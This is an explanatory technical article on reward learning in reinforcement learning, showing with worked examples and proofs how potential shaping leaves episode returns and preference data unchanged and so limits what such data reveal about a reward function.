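# Reward ambiguity from zero-initial potential shaping: what return data and preferences cannot reveal about a reward function

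## Rewards, returns and potential shaping

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function is the rule that assigns a reward, which is a number, to each step. Reward ambiguity occurs when several reward functions fit the same evidence equally well, so we can't tell from it which one is true. For example, if we know only that a journey earned 10 points in total, all 10 may have come from the first step or the last, or some steps may have lost points that later steps won back.

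Zero-initial potential shaping is a family of changes to a reward function that move reward between steps without changing the return of any complete trajectory. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, in a fixed environment, the only other changes that preserve every return are changes to rewards on steps that can never occur. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) had earlier introduced potential shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* as a safe way to speed up learning.

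### The decision process

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over start states, and a transition distribution that gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. It also has a reward function R(s,a,s') and a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Many texts, including Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), let the reward depend on s and a alone. Potential shaping generally needs R(s,a,s'), because the term it adds depends on s'.

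An episode is a whole trajectory from a start state onward. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R(s_0,a_0,s_1) + γR(s_1,a_1,s_2) + γ²R(s_2,a_2,s_3) + …

An episode either goes on forever or ends in a terminal state. Skalse and colleagues cover both cases with one formula by treating a terminal state as one that the agent can never leave and that gives a reward of 0 at every later step. A clip is a finite piece of a trajectory and may begin at any state. Its return is the same sum, stopped at the clip's last step.

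Since chance may enter through the environment or the policy, most of the theory works with averages. The value function is the expected return from a state onward:

V_π(s) = E[G, starting in s and following π]

The Q-function is the same quantity with the first action fixed:

Q_π(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s') + γV_π(s')]

The expected return of a policy π is the average of V_π over the start states. Ranking all policies by expected return gives the policy order, and the optimal policies are those at the top.

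Here is a very small environment. The agent starts in s0 and chooses "left", which leads to state A, or "right", which leads to state B. From either one the next step leads to the terminal state T. The discount is 0.9. The step left pays 0, the step right pays 1, the step from A to T pays 2 and the step from B to T pays 0. There are only two episodes:

- left: 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8
- right: 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

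The optimal policy goes left, although going right gives a larger reward at the first step. A policy that goes left with probability p has an expected return of 1 + 0.8p, so the policy order ranks policies by p.

### Learning a reward function from data

In the example, someone wrote down the four rewards. This is often hard for real tasks, because a hand-written rule may fail to encourage the behaviour its designer intended. In reward learning, an algorithm instead infers the reward function from data that people find easier to supply, often even for tasks whose reward function they could not write as a formula. A person may score each episode or pick the better of two. In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert demonstrates the task and the algorithm looks for rewards that would explain the expert's actions.

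Skalse and colleagues model a data source as a function f of the reward function R. For scored episodes, f(R) is the list of the returns of all possible episodes under R. For a noisy judge, f(R) is the probability with which the judge prefers each episode to each other episode. With unlimited data, a learner can work out f(R) exactly, and a sensible learner will then choose some reward function R' with f(R') = f(R). If two reward functions R1 and R2 have f(R1) = f(R2), no amount of data from that source can distinguish them, so the reward function is only partially identifiable.

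The ambiguity left by a data source can be described by the changes to R that leave the data unchanged. A data source determines R up to a set of transformations if f(R1) = f(R2) holds exactly when some transformation in the set turns R1 into R2. Proving this requires showing both that every transformation in the set leaves the data unchanged and that any two reward functions that give the same data are related by a transformation in the set.

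This ambiguity may be harmless. Suppose someone wants the learned reward function in order to compute g(R), such as an optimal policy. The use g tolerates the ambiguity of the source f if f(R1) = f(R2) implies g(R1) = g(R2). Every reward function the learner could settle on then leads to the same result. Ambiguity also carries over to anything computed from f alone, because if g can be computed that way, g(R) contains no information about R that f(R) lacks.

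In the small environment, suppose a second reward function gives -9 for left, 5.5 for right, 12 for A to T and -5 for B to T. The left episode still returns -9 + 0.9 × 12 = 1.8, and the right episode still returns 5.5 - 0.9 × 5 = 1. A learner that sees only these returns has no basis for choosing between the two reward functions, even if it sees each episode a million times. This ambiguity is tolerable for deciding which way to go, since both functions favor left. It matters a great deal for judging whether the step left was good in itself, because one function assigns that step 0 and the other assigns it -9.

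The framework is an idealisation that assumes infinite data, generated by the process the learner has in mind. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that actual data sets may be quite small and that human demonstrators rarely fit the usual models. But smaller data sets can only increase the ambiguity, so collecting more of the same data won't remove an ambiguity that remains with infinite data.

### Potential shaping

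The four odd numbers in the second reward function come from a method that researchers first devised for a different purpose. In many tasks the reward is sparse, meaning that the agent receives 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for everything else. As *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains, all failed attempts then have the same total reward, so the agent has nothing to guide its search until it happens to reach a goal. Reward shaping addresses this by adding reward along the way, but it can go badly wrong.

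The best-known failure comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which rewarded a simulated rider for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, illustrates the mistake with an example in which every step has a reward of -1 and each step in the right direction gets a bonus of 3. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives -1, so each round trip gives 1. Without discounting, going back and forth forever gives more total reward than reaching the goal, however large the reward there.

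Ng and colleagues traced well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that lack a particular form. To build a reward of the right form, assign a number Φ(s) to each state, with zero at terminal states. This is the potential function. Then replace the reward of every step by

R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') - Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses reward when it moves back down. In Klassen's version of the bicycle example, the potential rises by 3 per state, so a step forward gives a reward of -1 + 3 = 2 and a step back gives -1 - 3 = -4. Going forward and back now gives a total of -2, the same as without any bonus.

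Ng and colleagues proved that this addition never changes which policies are optimal, and that any other addition might, unless more is known about the environment. They also reported large reductions in learning time. Klassen describes one of their test cases as a grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, where each step gave a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8. The potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8, which roughly estimates the optimal value of each square. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, later proved that a learner with such shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that has no shaping rewards but starts with suitable Q-values. The potential function therefore amounts to a first guess at those values, and better guesses help more. *Improving the Effectiveness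 of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the choice of Φ can still affect the speed of learning, although it does not change the optimal policy.

### Why the total stays the same

Take a clip of n steps, from s_0 to s_n, and add up only the shaping terms, each with its discount:

(γΦ(s_1) - Φ(s_0)) + γ(γΦ(s_2) - Φ(s_1)) + γ²(γΦ(s_3) - Φ(s_2)) + … + γ^(n-1)(γΦ(s_n) - Φ(s_(n-1)))

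The first bracket contributes γΦ(s_1), and the second takes the same amount away. The second contributes γ²Φ(s_2), which the third takes away, and so on down the line. Only the two ends remain:

G'(clip) = G(clip) + γ^n Φ(s_n) - Φ(s_0)

For an infinite episode, let n grow. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, meaning that its values stay within some fixed limits, then γ^n Φ(s_n) shrinks to zero and leaves

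G'(episode) = G(episode) - Φ(s_0)

The difference between the shaped and original returns depends only on the starting state. From any given state s, shaping lowers the return of every continuation by the same amount, Φ(s). V and Q therefore both fall by Φ(s), so the actions keep their order and the optimal policy stays the same.

Both conditions are needed. With γ = 1, an agent that moves forever between two states with potentials 0 and 5 has a shaping total that keeps jumping between 0 and 5. With γ < 1, an unbounded potential can grow as fast as the discount shrinks it. In an endless corridor of states 0, 1, 2 and so on, with Φ(i) = 1/γ^i, an agent that walks down the corridor receives a shaping term of exactly 0 at each step, while one that stays in state 0 loses 1 - γ per step, a discounted total of 1. The two episodes begin in the same state, but shaping changes their returns by different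 amounts. With finitely many states, as Skalse and colleagues assume, every potential function is bounded, so this second problem cannot arise.

When episodes end, terminal states need zero potential. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a counterexample for implementations that ignore this rule. From one state, the agent can enter a terminal state with reward 100 or another with reward 0. If their potentials are 10 and 1000, then with a discount of 0.9 the shaped rewards are 109 and 900, so the agent prefers the state with reward 0. The shaping terms would still cancel if the agent stayed in that state, because it would receive a shaping term of -100 at every further step, and the discounted sum of those terms, -900, would offset the whole surplus. But a program that stops the episode on arrival leaves those terms out. Setting Φ to zero at terminal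 states prevents the surplus.

A time limit causes the same difficulty, because it stops an episode in a state that need not be terminal. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that stopping after H steps leaves the term γ^H Φ(s_H), which depends on the state the policy has reached. With a discount of 0.99 and a limit of 100 steps, this term is still more than a third of the last state's potential. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential of each trajectory's last state to zero, even if the same state keeps its ordinary potential in other trajectories.

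With that rule in place, the shaping terms have the correct total over an episode even when those for single steps seem to favor the wrong action. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) works through a navigation task with lava in which the potential rises from -1 at the start as the agent gets closer to the goal. Halfway there, the best step forward has a shaping term of at most 0.12, while a step into the lava, which ends the episode, has one of 0.5. The discounted shaping terms add up to exactly 1 in every episode that ends, whether in the lava or at the goal, so the two outcomes differ only in the task's own reward.

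Potential shaping changes an episode's return by -Φ(s_0), so its effect on returns depends only on the potential at the start state. A potential function is zero-initial if it equals zero at every start state, in which case no episode's return changes. It is k-initial if it equals the same constant k at every start state, in which case every return falls by k and the differences between returns stay the same. For example, in an environment without terminal states and with a discount of 0.9, adding 1 to every reward is potential shaping with Φ = -10 everywhere, and every return rises by 10.

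The second reward function in the small environment comes from a zero-initial potential, with Φ equal to 0 at s0 and T, -10 at A and 5 at B:

| Step | Original reward | Calculation | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 to A ("left") | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × (-10) - 0 | -9 |
| s0 to B ("right") | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 5 - 0 | 5.5 |
| A to T | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 10 | 12 |
| B to T | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 - 5 | -5 |

Returns also stay the same for potentials other than -10 and 5. If A has potential x, the step left has reward 0.9x and the step from A to T has reward 2 - x, so the return of the left episode is 0.9x + 0.9(2 - x) = 1.8 for every x.

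A potential that isn't zero at the start changes the returns. Klassen remarks that setting Φ equal to the optimal value of each state would make learning easy. Here those values are 1.8 at s0, 2 at A and 0 at B. The step right then has a reward of -0.8 and the other three steps have a reward of 0, so an agent that considered only its next reward would already choose correctly. The returns are now 0 and -0.8 instead of 1.8 and 1. Someone who sees only the gap between the returns would miss this change, because the gap is still 0.8.

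## When every episode comes with its exact return

Suppose a learner receives every possible episode with its exact return. In a fixed environment, these returns determine the reward function R up to zero-initial potential shaping and a mask of unreachable steps (Skalse and colleagues, Theorem 3.7).

An episode is possible if it begins in a start state and each of its steps has a positive probability. A step is reachable if at least one possible episode contains it. A mask of unreachable steps is any change to the rewards of steps that are not reachable. In the small environment, for example, no action leads directly from s0 to T, so a reward function could assign a reward of one million to that step without changing the return of any possible episode.

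The easy half of the theorem is that masks and shaping leave every return unchanged, because a mask changes rewards only on steps that never occur and the shaping terms cancel over each episode. The hard half is to show that no other changes preserve every return, meaning that if two reward functions give every possible episode the same return, then some zero-initial potential turns one into the other on every reachable step.

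### Finding the potential

The proof, which constructs this potential from the returns, comes from Lemma B.3 in the paper. That lemma allows the returns to differ by a constant k, and Theorem 3.7 is the case k = 0.

Let R and R' be two reward functions that give every possible episode the same return, and pick any reachable state s. Some clip p leads from a start state to s in n steps. Let q be any possible continuation from s. Joining p and q gives a possible episode, and its return splits into two parts:

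G(p then q) = G(p) + γ^n G(q)

G'(p then q) = G'(p) + γ^n G'(q)

The left-hand sides are equal by assumption. Subtracting one line from the other and dividing by γ^n gives

G(q) - G'(q) = (G'(p) - G(p)) / γ^n

The gap between the two returns from s onward is the same for every continuation q, because q does not appear on the right. The gap doesn't depend on the route to s either, because the clip p does not appear on the left. It therefore depends only on s, and we can call it Φ(s).

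This Φ is a zero-initial potential function. If s is a start state, we can take p to be empty, so the gap is 0. If s is terminal, both reward functions give 0 from then on, and the gap is again 0.

It remains to check that Φ turns R into R'. Take a reachable step from s by action a to s', followed by any possible continuation q' from s'. The return from s onward is R(s,a,s') + γG(q') under the first reward function and R'(s,a,s') + γG'(q') under the second. The difference between these two returns is Φ(s), and the difference between G(q') and G'(q') is Φ(s'), so

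Φ(s) = R(s,a,s') - R'(s,a,s') + γΦ(s')

Rearranging gives R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') - Φ(s), which is potential shaping. The two reward functions may also differ in other ways on unreachable steps, which a mask accounts for.

The two reward functions from the small environment show why this works. On the way to A, the original function gives 0 and the shaped function gives -9. A unit of reward at A counts for only 0.9, so the shaped function must give 9/0.9 = 10 more from A onward to reach the same total. This surplus must be the same whatever the agent does next, because the shortfall is already fixed when the agent reaches A. The formula gives Φ(A) = (-9 - 0)/0.9 = -10, and the step from A to T confirms it, since 2 - 12 = -10. For B, the two calculations are (5.5 - 1)/0.9 = 5 and 0 - (-5) = 5.

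The proof needs a discount above 0, because it divides by γ^n. With γ = 0, only the first reward of an episode counts, and the returns contain no information about later rewards. The proof also needs rewards that don't depend on how the agent reached a state. Suppose left and right both led to a single state C and then to T. If a change to an ordinary reward function moves 5 points past C on one route, it has to do the same on the other, because both routes share the step from C to T. If that step could have a different reward for each route, one could shift points along only one route, and no potential on the states would describe the change.

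The learner must also see every possible episode, or enough of them to work out the returns of the rest. If no observed episode goes right, the rewards for going right and for the step from B to T could be anything. This is a different problem from shaping, because the return of the episode that goes right is unknown too.

The scores given to episodes may be the true returns multiplied by an unknown positive constant c. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers this case for trajectories from a given start state. The returns under a second reward function are c times those under the first exactly when multiplying the first by c and then shaping it with a potential that is zero at that state produces the second. Not knowing the scale therefore adds one unknown number, c, to the ambiguity.

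The theorem also holds when transitions are random, because each return comes from a single episode, not an average over many. Suppose going left leads to A with probability 0.8 and to B with probability 0.2. Raising the reward for the step to A by 1 and lowering the reward for the step to B by 4 leaves all Q-values and the average reward for going left unchanged, since 0.8 × 1 - 0.2 × 4 = 0. But an episode that goes left to A now returns 1 more, and one that goes left to B returns 4 less, so exact returns reveal the change.

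As Skalse and colleagues note, exact Q-values cannot reveal a swap of this kind, but they do reveal potential shaping, which lowers Q(s,a) by Φ(s). Exact returns reveal the swap but not the shaping, so a learner with both could work out the reward of every reachable step.

### The return map as a matrix

Each return is a weighted sum of rewards, so the map from reward functions to returns is linear. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, write this return map as a matrix for rewards that depend on the state alone. With rewards on steps, the matrix has one row for each possible episode and one column for each reachable step. The entry is the discount that the step receives in that episode, or 0 if the episode doesn't contain it. If a step occurs several times, its discounts add up. For the small environment the matrix is:

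| Episode | s0 to A | s0 to B | A to T | B to T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Multiplying the matrix of discounted transition counts by either the original rewards (0, 1, 2, 0) or the shaped rewards (-9, 5.5, 12, -5) gives the returns 1.8 and 1.

Two reward functions give the same returns exactly when the matrix sends their difference to zero. The differences with this property form the kernel of the return map. Here the two rows are independent, so the matrix has rank 2. With four rewards and rank 2, the kernel has 4 - 2 = 2 dimensions. Two vectors span it:

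- (0.9, 0, -1, 0), the shaping terms for a potential of 1 at A and 0 elsewhere
- (0, 0.9, 0, -1), the shaping terms for a potential of 1 at B and 0 elsewhere

The shaped rewards minus the original ones are (-9, 4.5, 10, -5), which is -10 times the first vector plus 5 times the second. These multipliers are the potentials at A and B.

The kernel depends on the environment and the discount but not on the rewards. The ambiguity is therefore the same size whatever the true reward function is, and one can calculate it before collecting any data.

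We can derive this size from Theorem 3.7, which doesn't state it as a number. By the theorem, the kernel over reachable steps consists of the shaping terms of zero-initial potentials. Such a potential must be zero at start and terminal states, and it can take any value at each of the m other reachable states. The kernel has m dimensions if different potentials always give different shaping terms, so we have to show that no nonzero potential has shaping terms that are all zero.

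If all the shaping terms are zero, then Φ(s') = Φ(s)/γ on every reachable step. The potential is 0 at every start state, so by induction it is 0 at every reachable state. Only the zero potential therefore makes all the shaping terms zero, so the kernel has exactly one dimension for each reachable state that is neither a start state nor terminal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar basis, built from potentials that are 1 at one state and 0 elsewhere, to show that the space of all potential-shaping terms has one dimension per state. Fixing the potential at the start and terminal states removes the dimensions for those states.

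In the small environment, the states whose potentials can vary are A and B. In a ten-step corridor with a single episode, there are nine such states between the start and the end, so the kernel has nine dimensions. The return gives only one equation for ten unknown rewards, so most of the reward function stays unknown.

An environment with more choices leaves a smaller share unknown. One example is a 10 by 10 grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, where the agent can move to any adjacent cell and the episode ends at the goal. This grid has 358 reachable steps and 98 cells other than the start and the goal. The kernel has 98 dimensions, so the return map has rank 260 and the returns fix 260 independent combinations of the 358 rewards.

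The rank also limits how much data the learner needs. The exact returns of 260 well-chosen episodes in the grid determine the return of every other possible episode.

The combinations that the returns fix include comparisons between parts of episodes. Take two routes with the same first cell, last cell and number of steps. Shaping changes the return of each route by γ^n Φ(s_n) - Φ(s_0), where s_0 and s_n are now the route's first and last cells, so the difference between the two returns stays the same. Exact episode returns are therefore enough to determine which route is better and by how much, but not what either route is worth by itself.

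### When rewards depend on less than the whole step

Many learning algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, or on the state alone. This assumption can only shrink the ambiguity, because it removes candidates from the set of reward functions. How much it removes depends on the environment.

Restricting rewards to the form R(s,a) does not reduce the ambiguity in a deterministic environment. The state and action determine the next state, so R(s,a) can express every shaping term. In the small environment, the four steps correspond to four state-action pairs, so the kernel still has two dimensions.

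Random transitions make the assumption more restrictive. If one action can lead to several next states, its shaping term γΦ(s') - Φ(s) must be the same for all of them, so those states must have equal potentials. Suppose a gust of wind in the grid can carry the agent to any adjacent cell, whatever move it chose. All the neighbors of a cell then need the same potential. If we color the grid like a chessboard, all cells of the same color must have equal potentials. The start and the goal are in opposite corners and have the same color, so every cell of that color has potential 0. The cells of the other color share one free value, so the kernel has only one dimension for rewards R(s,a), compared with 98 for rewards R(s,a,s').

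Requiring the reward to depend only on the current state limits the possible changes even when transitions are deterministic. In the small environment, left and right both begin in s0, so any change must add the same amount to both steps. Therefore 0.9Φ(A) = 0.9Φ(B), so the potentials at A and B are equal. The kernel is now one-dimensional and consists of changes that add 0.9x at s0 and subtract x at both A and B.

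Lang and colleagues give an even smaller example, in which the agent goes from state a to state b and the episode then ends. The return includes a reward for each state, including the last. Adding 1 to the reward at a and subtracting 1/γ from the reward at b leaves the return unchanged, since 1 - γ × 1/γ = 0. If rewards are assigned to steps instead, b is an ordinary state followed by one last step to a terminal state, and the change is potential shaping with a potential of 1/γ at b.

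Assuming a simpler reward function can reduce the ambiguity, but the assumption has to be true. Skalse and colleagues point out that a designer can usually add auxiliary states to a task so that its rewards depend on the state alone. But a learner may have no data about those states, and then assuming a state-only reward means assuming that the next state (and perhaps the action) doesn't affect the true reward.

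In the small environment, the true rewards for left and right are 0 and 1, so they do not depend on the current state alone. A learner that assumes they do can still fit both returns perfectly, for example with rewards of 1 at s0, 0.89 at A and 0 at B. Every state-only reward function that fits the data makes A better than B by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, but the true difference between their rewards is 2. The assumption narrows the ambiguity and makes the learner certain of a wrong answer, and the learner cannot detect the mistake from the returns.

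The same applies to rewards built from features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse rewards that are weighted sums of features, which may be hand-designed reward terms or the output of a pretrained model. An episode's return is then the weighted sum of its feature totals, so a change of weights is undetectable only if it adds zero to the return of every episode. With one feature for going right and one for the step from A to T, the returns 1 and 1.8 uniquely determine the weights as 1 and 2, which are the original rewards. But if the true rewards were the shaped ones, the learner would receive the same returns and infer the same weights.

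### How episodes end

In Lemma B.3, terminal states have zero potential because no reward function can give them any later reward. Someone who adds shaping terms by hand has to enforce this zero potential. Grześ describes his own earlier remedy, which set the last step's shaping term to zero instead of the last state's potential. This doesn't solve the problem, because the potentials of the states just before the end can then distort the returns in the same way.

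In the small environment, if we keep the shaping terms for the steps left and right but drop those for the last steps, the rewards are -9 for left, 5.5 for right, 2 for A to T and 0 for B to T. The returns are then -7.2 for going left and 5.5 for going right, which makes right look better. With zero potential at T, the last steps have shaping terms of 10 and -5, which after discounting cancel those of the first steps.

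Whether adding a constant c to every reward is safe also depends on terminal states. Without them, adding c is shaping with the constant potential c/(γ - 1). With them, the potential must be zero at the end, so shaping would add c/(1 - γ) to the last step, not just c. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that earlier work on constant reward shifts omitted this condition and warns that such a shift can change the optimal policy.

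The reason is that adding a constant c to every reward changes the return more in longer episodes. Over n steps it adds c(1 - γ^n)/(1 - γ). With a discount of 0.9 and c = 1, that is 1 for one step, 1.9 for two steps and about 6.5 for ten steps. In the small environment both episodes have two steps, so adding 1 to each reward raises both returns by 1.9 and the gap stays at 0.8. If going right instead led straight to T, still with a reward of 1, the returns would again be 1.8 and 1. Subtracting 1 from every reward would then change them to -0.1 and 0, and going right would become optimal.

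If every episode has the same length, adding a constant to the reward at each step changes all returns equally. Lang and colleagues use this fact for episodes that stop at a fixed time. But with a fixed cut-off, potential shaping leaves the term γ^H Φ(s_H) in the return, so every return stays the same only if the potential is zero at every state where the cut-off can occur.

Suppose an episode in the grid without wind stops after 100 steps if the agent hasn't reached the goal. After an even number of steps, the agent is always on a cell of the same color as the start, so all 50 cells of that color need zero potential and the other 50 remain free. If the limit is 101 steps, the 50 cells of the other color need zero potential, and 48 cells remain free. Without a limit, 98 are free.

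Theorem 3.7 applies to the cut-off again if the state includes the step number. The last moment then becomes a terminal state, and a cell can have a different potential at each step. This treatment suits Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's setup, which has a separate reward function for each time step up to the horizon. Grześ's rule for the last state of a trajectory also makes the potential depend on when the episode stops.

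If the reward function can't depend on the step number, the potentials have to combine so that each step has the same shaping term whenever it occurs. Some changes to the reward function meet this condition even though no fixed zero-initial potential produces them. Suppose an agent starts in x, moves to y, back to x and to y again, and then stops. A fixed zero-initial potential would have to be zero at x, where the episode starts, and at y, where it stops, so it would change nothing. The return still doesn't determine both rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 0.9 to each step from x to y and subtracting 1.81 from the step from y to x leaves the return unchanged, because 0.9 - 0.9 × 1.81 + 0.81 × 0.9 = 0. This change comes from a potential of 1 at y after one step and -0.9 at x after two steps. Skalse and colleagues leave the general effect of minimum and maximum trajectory lengths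 to future work.

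## When a judge compares whole episodes

People generally find it easier to say which of two journeys was better than to score one at, say, 1.8 points, so a learner can ask a judge to compare episodes instead of scoring them. This loses surprisingly little information. If the judge makes the right kind of mistakes, comparisons determine every return up to one shared constant.

### From choices to returns

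The usual model of a fallible judge is the Boltzmann comparison. If two episodes have returns G1 and G2, the judge picks the first with probability

P = exp(βG1) / (exp(βG1) + exp(βG2)) = σ(β(G1 - G2))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(-x)), and β is a positive number that describes how reliable the judge is. With β near 0 the judge practically tosses a coin, and with a very large β the judge almost always picks the better episode. Only the difference between the returns matters, so we can solve for it:

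G1 - G2 = (1/β) ln(P / (1 - P))

In the small environment, left returns 1.8 and right returns 1. With β = 1, the judge picks left with probability σ(0.8) = 0.69. A learner that sees the judge make this choice very many times can estimate this probability and recover the difference in returns, ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.8. If the judge compares every episode with one fixed episode, the learner can recover how much each return differs from the fixed episode's return, but not the fixed episode's return itself.

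According to Theorem 3.9 of Skalse and colleagues, Boltzmann comparisons of all possible episodes determine R up to k-initial potential shaping and a mask of unreachable steps. Two reward functions give the same choice probabilities exactly when their returns differ by the same constant k on every possible episode. The construction in the previous section then goes through with one change. If p is a clip of n steps from a start state to s, the potential is now

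Φ(s) = (k + G'(p) - G(p)) / γ^n

At a start state the clip is empty and n = 0, so the potential there is k instead of 0.

The table shows three reward functions that this judge's choices cannot distinguish. The last one has a potential of 3 at s0 and 0 elsewhere.

| Reward function | Rewards for left, right, A to T, B to T | Returns of left and right | Probability of picking left |
|---|---|---|---|
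| original | 0, 1, 2, 0 | 1.8 and 1 | 0.69 |
| zero-initial shaping | -9, 5.5, 12, -5 | 1.8 and 1 | 0.69 |
| 3-initial shaping | -3, -2, 2, 0 | -1.2 and -2 | 0.69 |

The free constant adds one dimension to the ambiguity. In the small environment, three of the four dimensions of the reward function are unknown, compared with two when the learner sees exact returns. In the 10 by 10 grid without wind, the number rises only from 98 to 99 out of 358.

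The constant must be the same at every start state. Suppose one episode starts in x and returns 2, and another starts in y and returns 1. A potential of 3 at x and 0 at y changes the returns to -1 and 1, which reverses the judge's preference. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves more generally that, for infinite episodes, some potential function reverses the preference between any two distributions over trajectories whose start-state distributions differ. If a judge only compares episodes from the same start state, as when people compare two answers to one prompt, each start state can have its own constant.

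### What the mistakes reveal

A judge who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who doesn't. In the small environment, a perfect judge always picks left, whether left is better by 0.8 or by 800. The Boltzmann judge picks left 69% of the time if the gap is 0.8 and 88% of the time if it is 2. Mistakes become rarer as the gap grows, so their frequency measures the gap. As Skalse and colleagues put it, the noise reveals cardinal information (the sizes of differences), while noiseless comparisons reveal only ordinal information (the order).

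Estimating the gap this way takes a lot of data. After 100 comparisons of left and right, the standard error of the observed frequency is almost 5 percentage points, so the estimated gap could easily be 0.6 or 1. Large gaps are even harder to estimate. With β = 1, the judge picks the worse episode about once in 22,000 comparisons if the gap is 10, and about once in 163,000 if the gap is 12. A learner with a few thousand comparisons will probably see no mistakes in either case. If there are episodes with returns in between, it can do better by estimating the smaller gaps and adding them up.

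The learner must also have the right model of the noise. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise don't reveal cardinal information. Suppose the judge picks the worse episode 10% of the time, regardless of the gap. The frequencies then show only which episode is better. But a learner that assumes Boltzmann noise with β = 1 would interpret each frequency of 0.9 as a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. In the small environment, it would conclude that left is better by 2.2 when the true gap is 0.8, and the data would fit this conclusion perfectly.

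With three episodes, the learner could detect the problem. If the best episode beats the middle one by 2.2 and the middle one beats the worst by 2.2, then the best should beat the worst by 4.4. The judge should therefore pick the best over the worst 99% of the time, but it does so only 90% of the time.

The learner can make subtler mistakes when the frequencies do depend on the gap. Suppose the judge perceives each gap with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, but the learner assumes Boltzmann noise with β = 1. A gap of 0.8 then produces a frequency of 0.79, from which the learner estimates a gap of 1.31. A gap of 1.6 produces a frequency of 0.945 and an estimate of 2.85. The second gap is twice the first, but the learner estimates that it is 2.17 times as large. A learner that used the true noise model could recover both gaps exactly, because the frequency always rises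 with the gap.

Skalse raises the same worry about demonstrations in the 2025 thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Skalse argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely free of error, so we need to know whether a slight error in the model leads to a slight or a large error in the inferred reward function.

Even if the noise has the Boltzmann form, the learner may not know β. It can then infer only the product β(G1 - G2) from the choices. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the frequencies unchanged, so the reward function is now also ambiguous up to multiplication by any positive constant. The learner can't distinguish a careful judge who sees a small difference from a careless judge who sees a large one. Adding a second judge with the same reward function doesn't solve this. If one judge picks left 69% of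 the time and the other 83%, the second judge's β is about twice the first's, but either β could still be any positive number.

### Choosing between gambles

A judge who makes no mistakes can still reveal cardinal information if the learner asks for comparisons between lotteries over episodes. A lottery is a probability distribution over episodes, such as an even chance of the best and the worst. If the judge always prefers the lottery with the higher expected return, these preferences determine R up to k-initial potential shaping, positive scaling and a mask of unreachable steps (Theorem 3.12).

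The result relies on the utility theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern (1947). They showed that if a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain consistency conditions, the person acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The preferences determine this function, which here is the return, up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive constant.

Suppose three episodes have returns 0, 1 and 3, and a judge chooses between the middle episode for certain and a gamble that gives the best with probability p and the worst otherwise. The gamble has an expected return of 3p, so the judge is indifferent when p = 1/3. If the returns were 0, 1 and 1.5, the judge would be indifferent at p = 2/3. The value of p at which the judge is indifferent shows where the middle return lies between the worst and the best. If each question halves the range in which this value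 can lie, ten answers locate it to within 0.001.

The learner still has to choose a zero and a unit for the scale. If each episode's return under R' is c times its return under R, minus a constant k, then multiplying R by c and applying k-initial shaping produces R' on every reachable step.

In the small environment, gambles are less informative than Boltzmann comparisons with a known β. There are only two episodes, so a lottery is a probability of going left, and the judge prefers the lottery with the higher probability. This shows that left is better, but the judge's preferences would be the same if the gap were any positive number instead of 0.8.

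The judge must also care only about the expected return. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of someone who prefers a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. If a learner fixes the worst return at 0 and the middle one at 5, and treats this choice as a comparison of expected returns, it will conclude that the best return is below 10, when it is actually 11. The choice reflects how much the judge values each return, which can differ from the return's size.

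Some judges have no indifference point. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes preferences in which no gain elsewhere can make up for any additional chance of an unsafe outcome. A single number can't represent such preferences, so the paper uses a pair of numbers. A safe outcome has the pair (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and an unsafe one has the pair (-1, 0). The judge prefers the option with the higher average first number, which is the one with the lower probability of an unsafe outcome, and compares the average second numbers only if there is a tie.

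If the worst of the three episodes is unsafe in this sense, the judge prefers the middle episode to every gamble with p below 1. A learner built on a single scale would keep raising p and end up rating the middle episode almost as good as the best one.

### Rankings without noise or gambles

Now suppose that the judge ranks episodes without mistakes and never considers gambles. The ranking stays the same under k-initial shaping, positive scaling and a mask of unreachable steps (Theorem 3.11). Unlike Theorems 3.9 and 3.12, Theorem 3.11 gives only a bound, because other changes may also preserve the ranking. Skalse and colleagues leave the exact ambiguity as an open problem.

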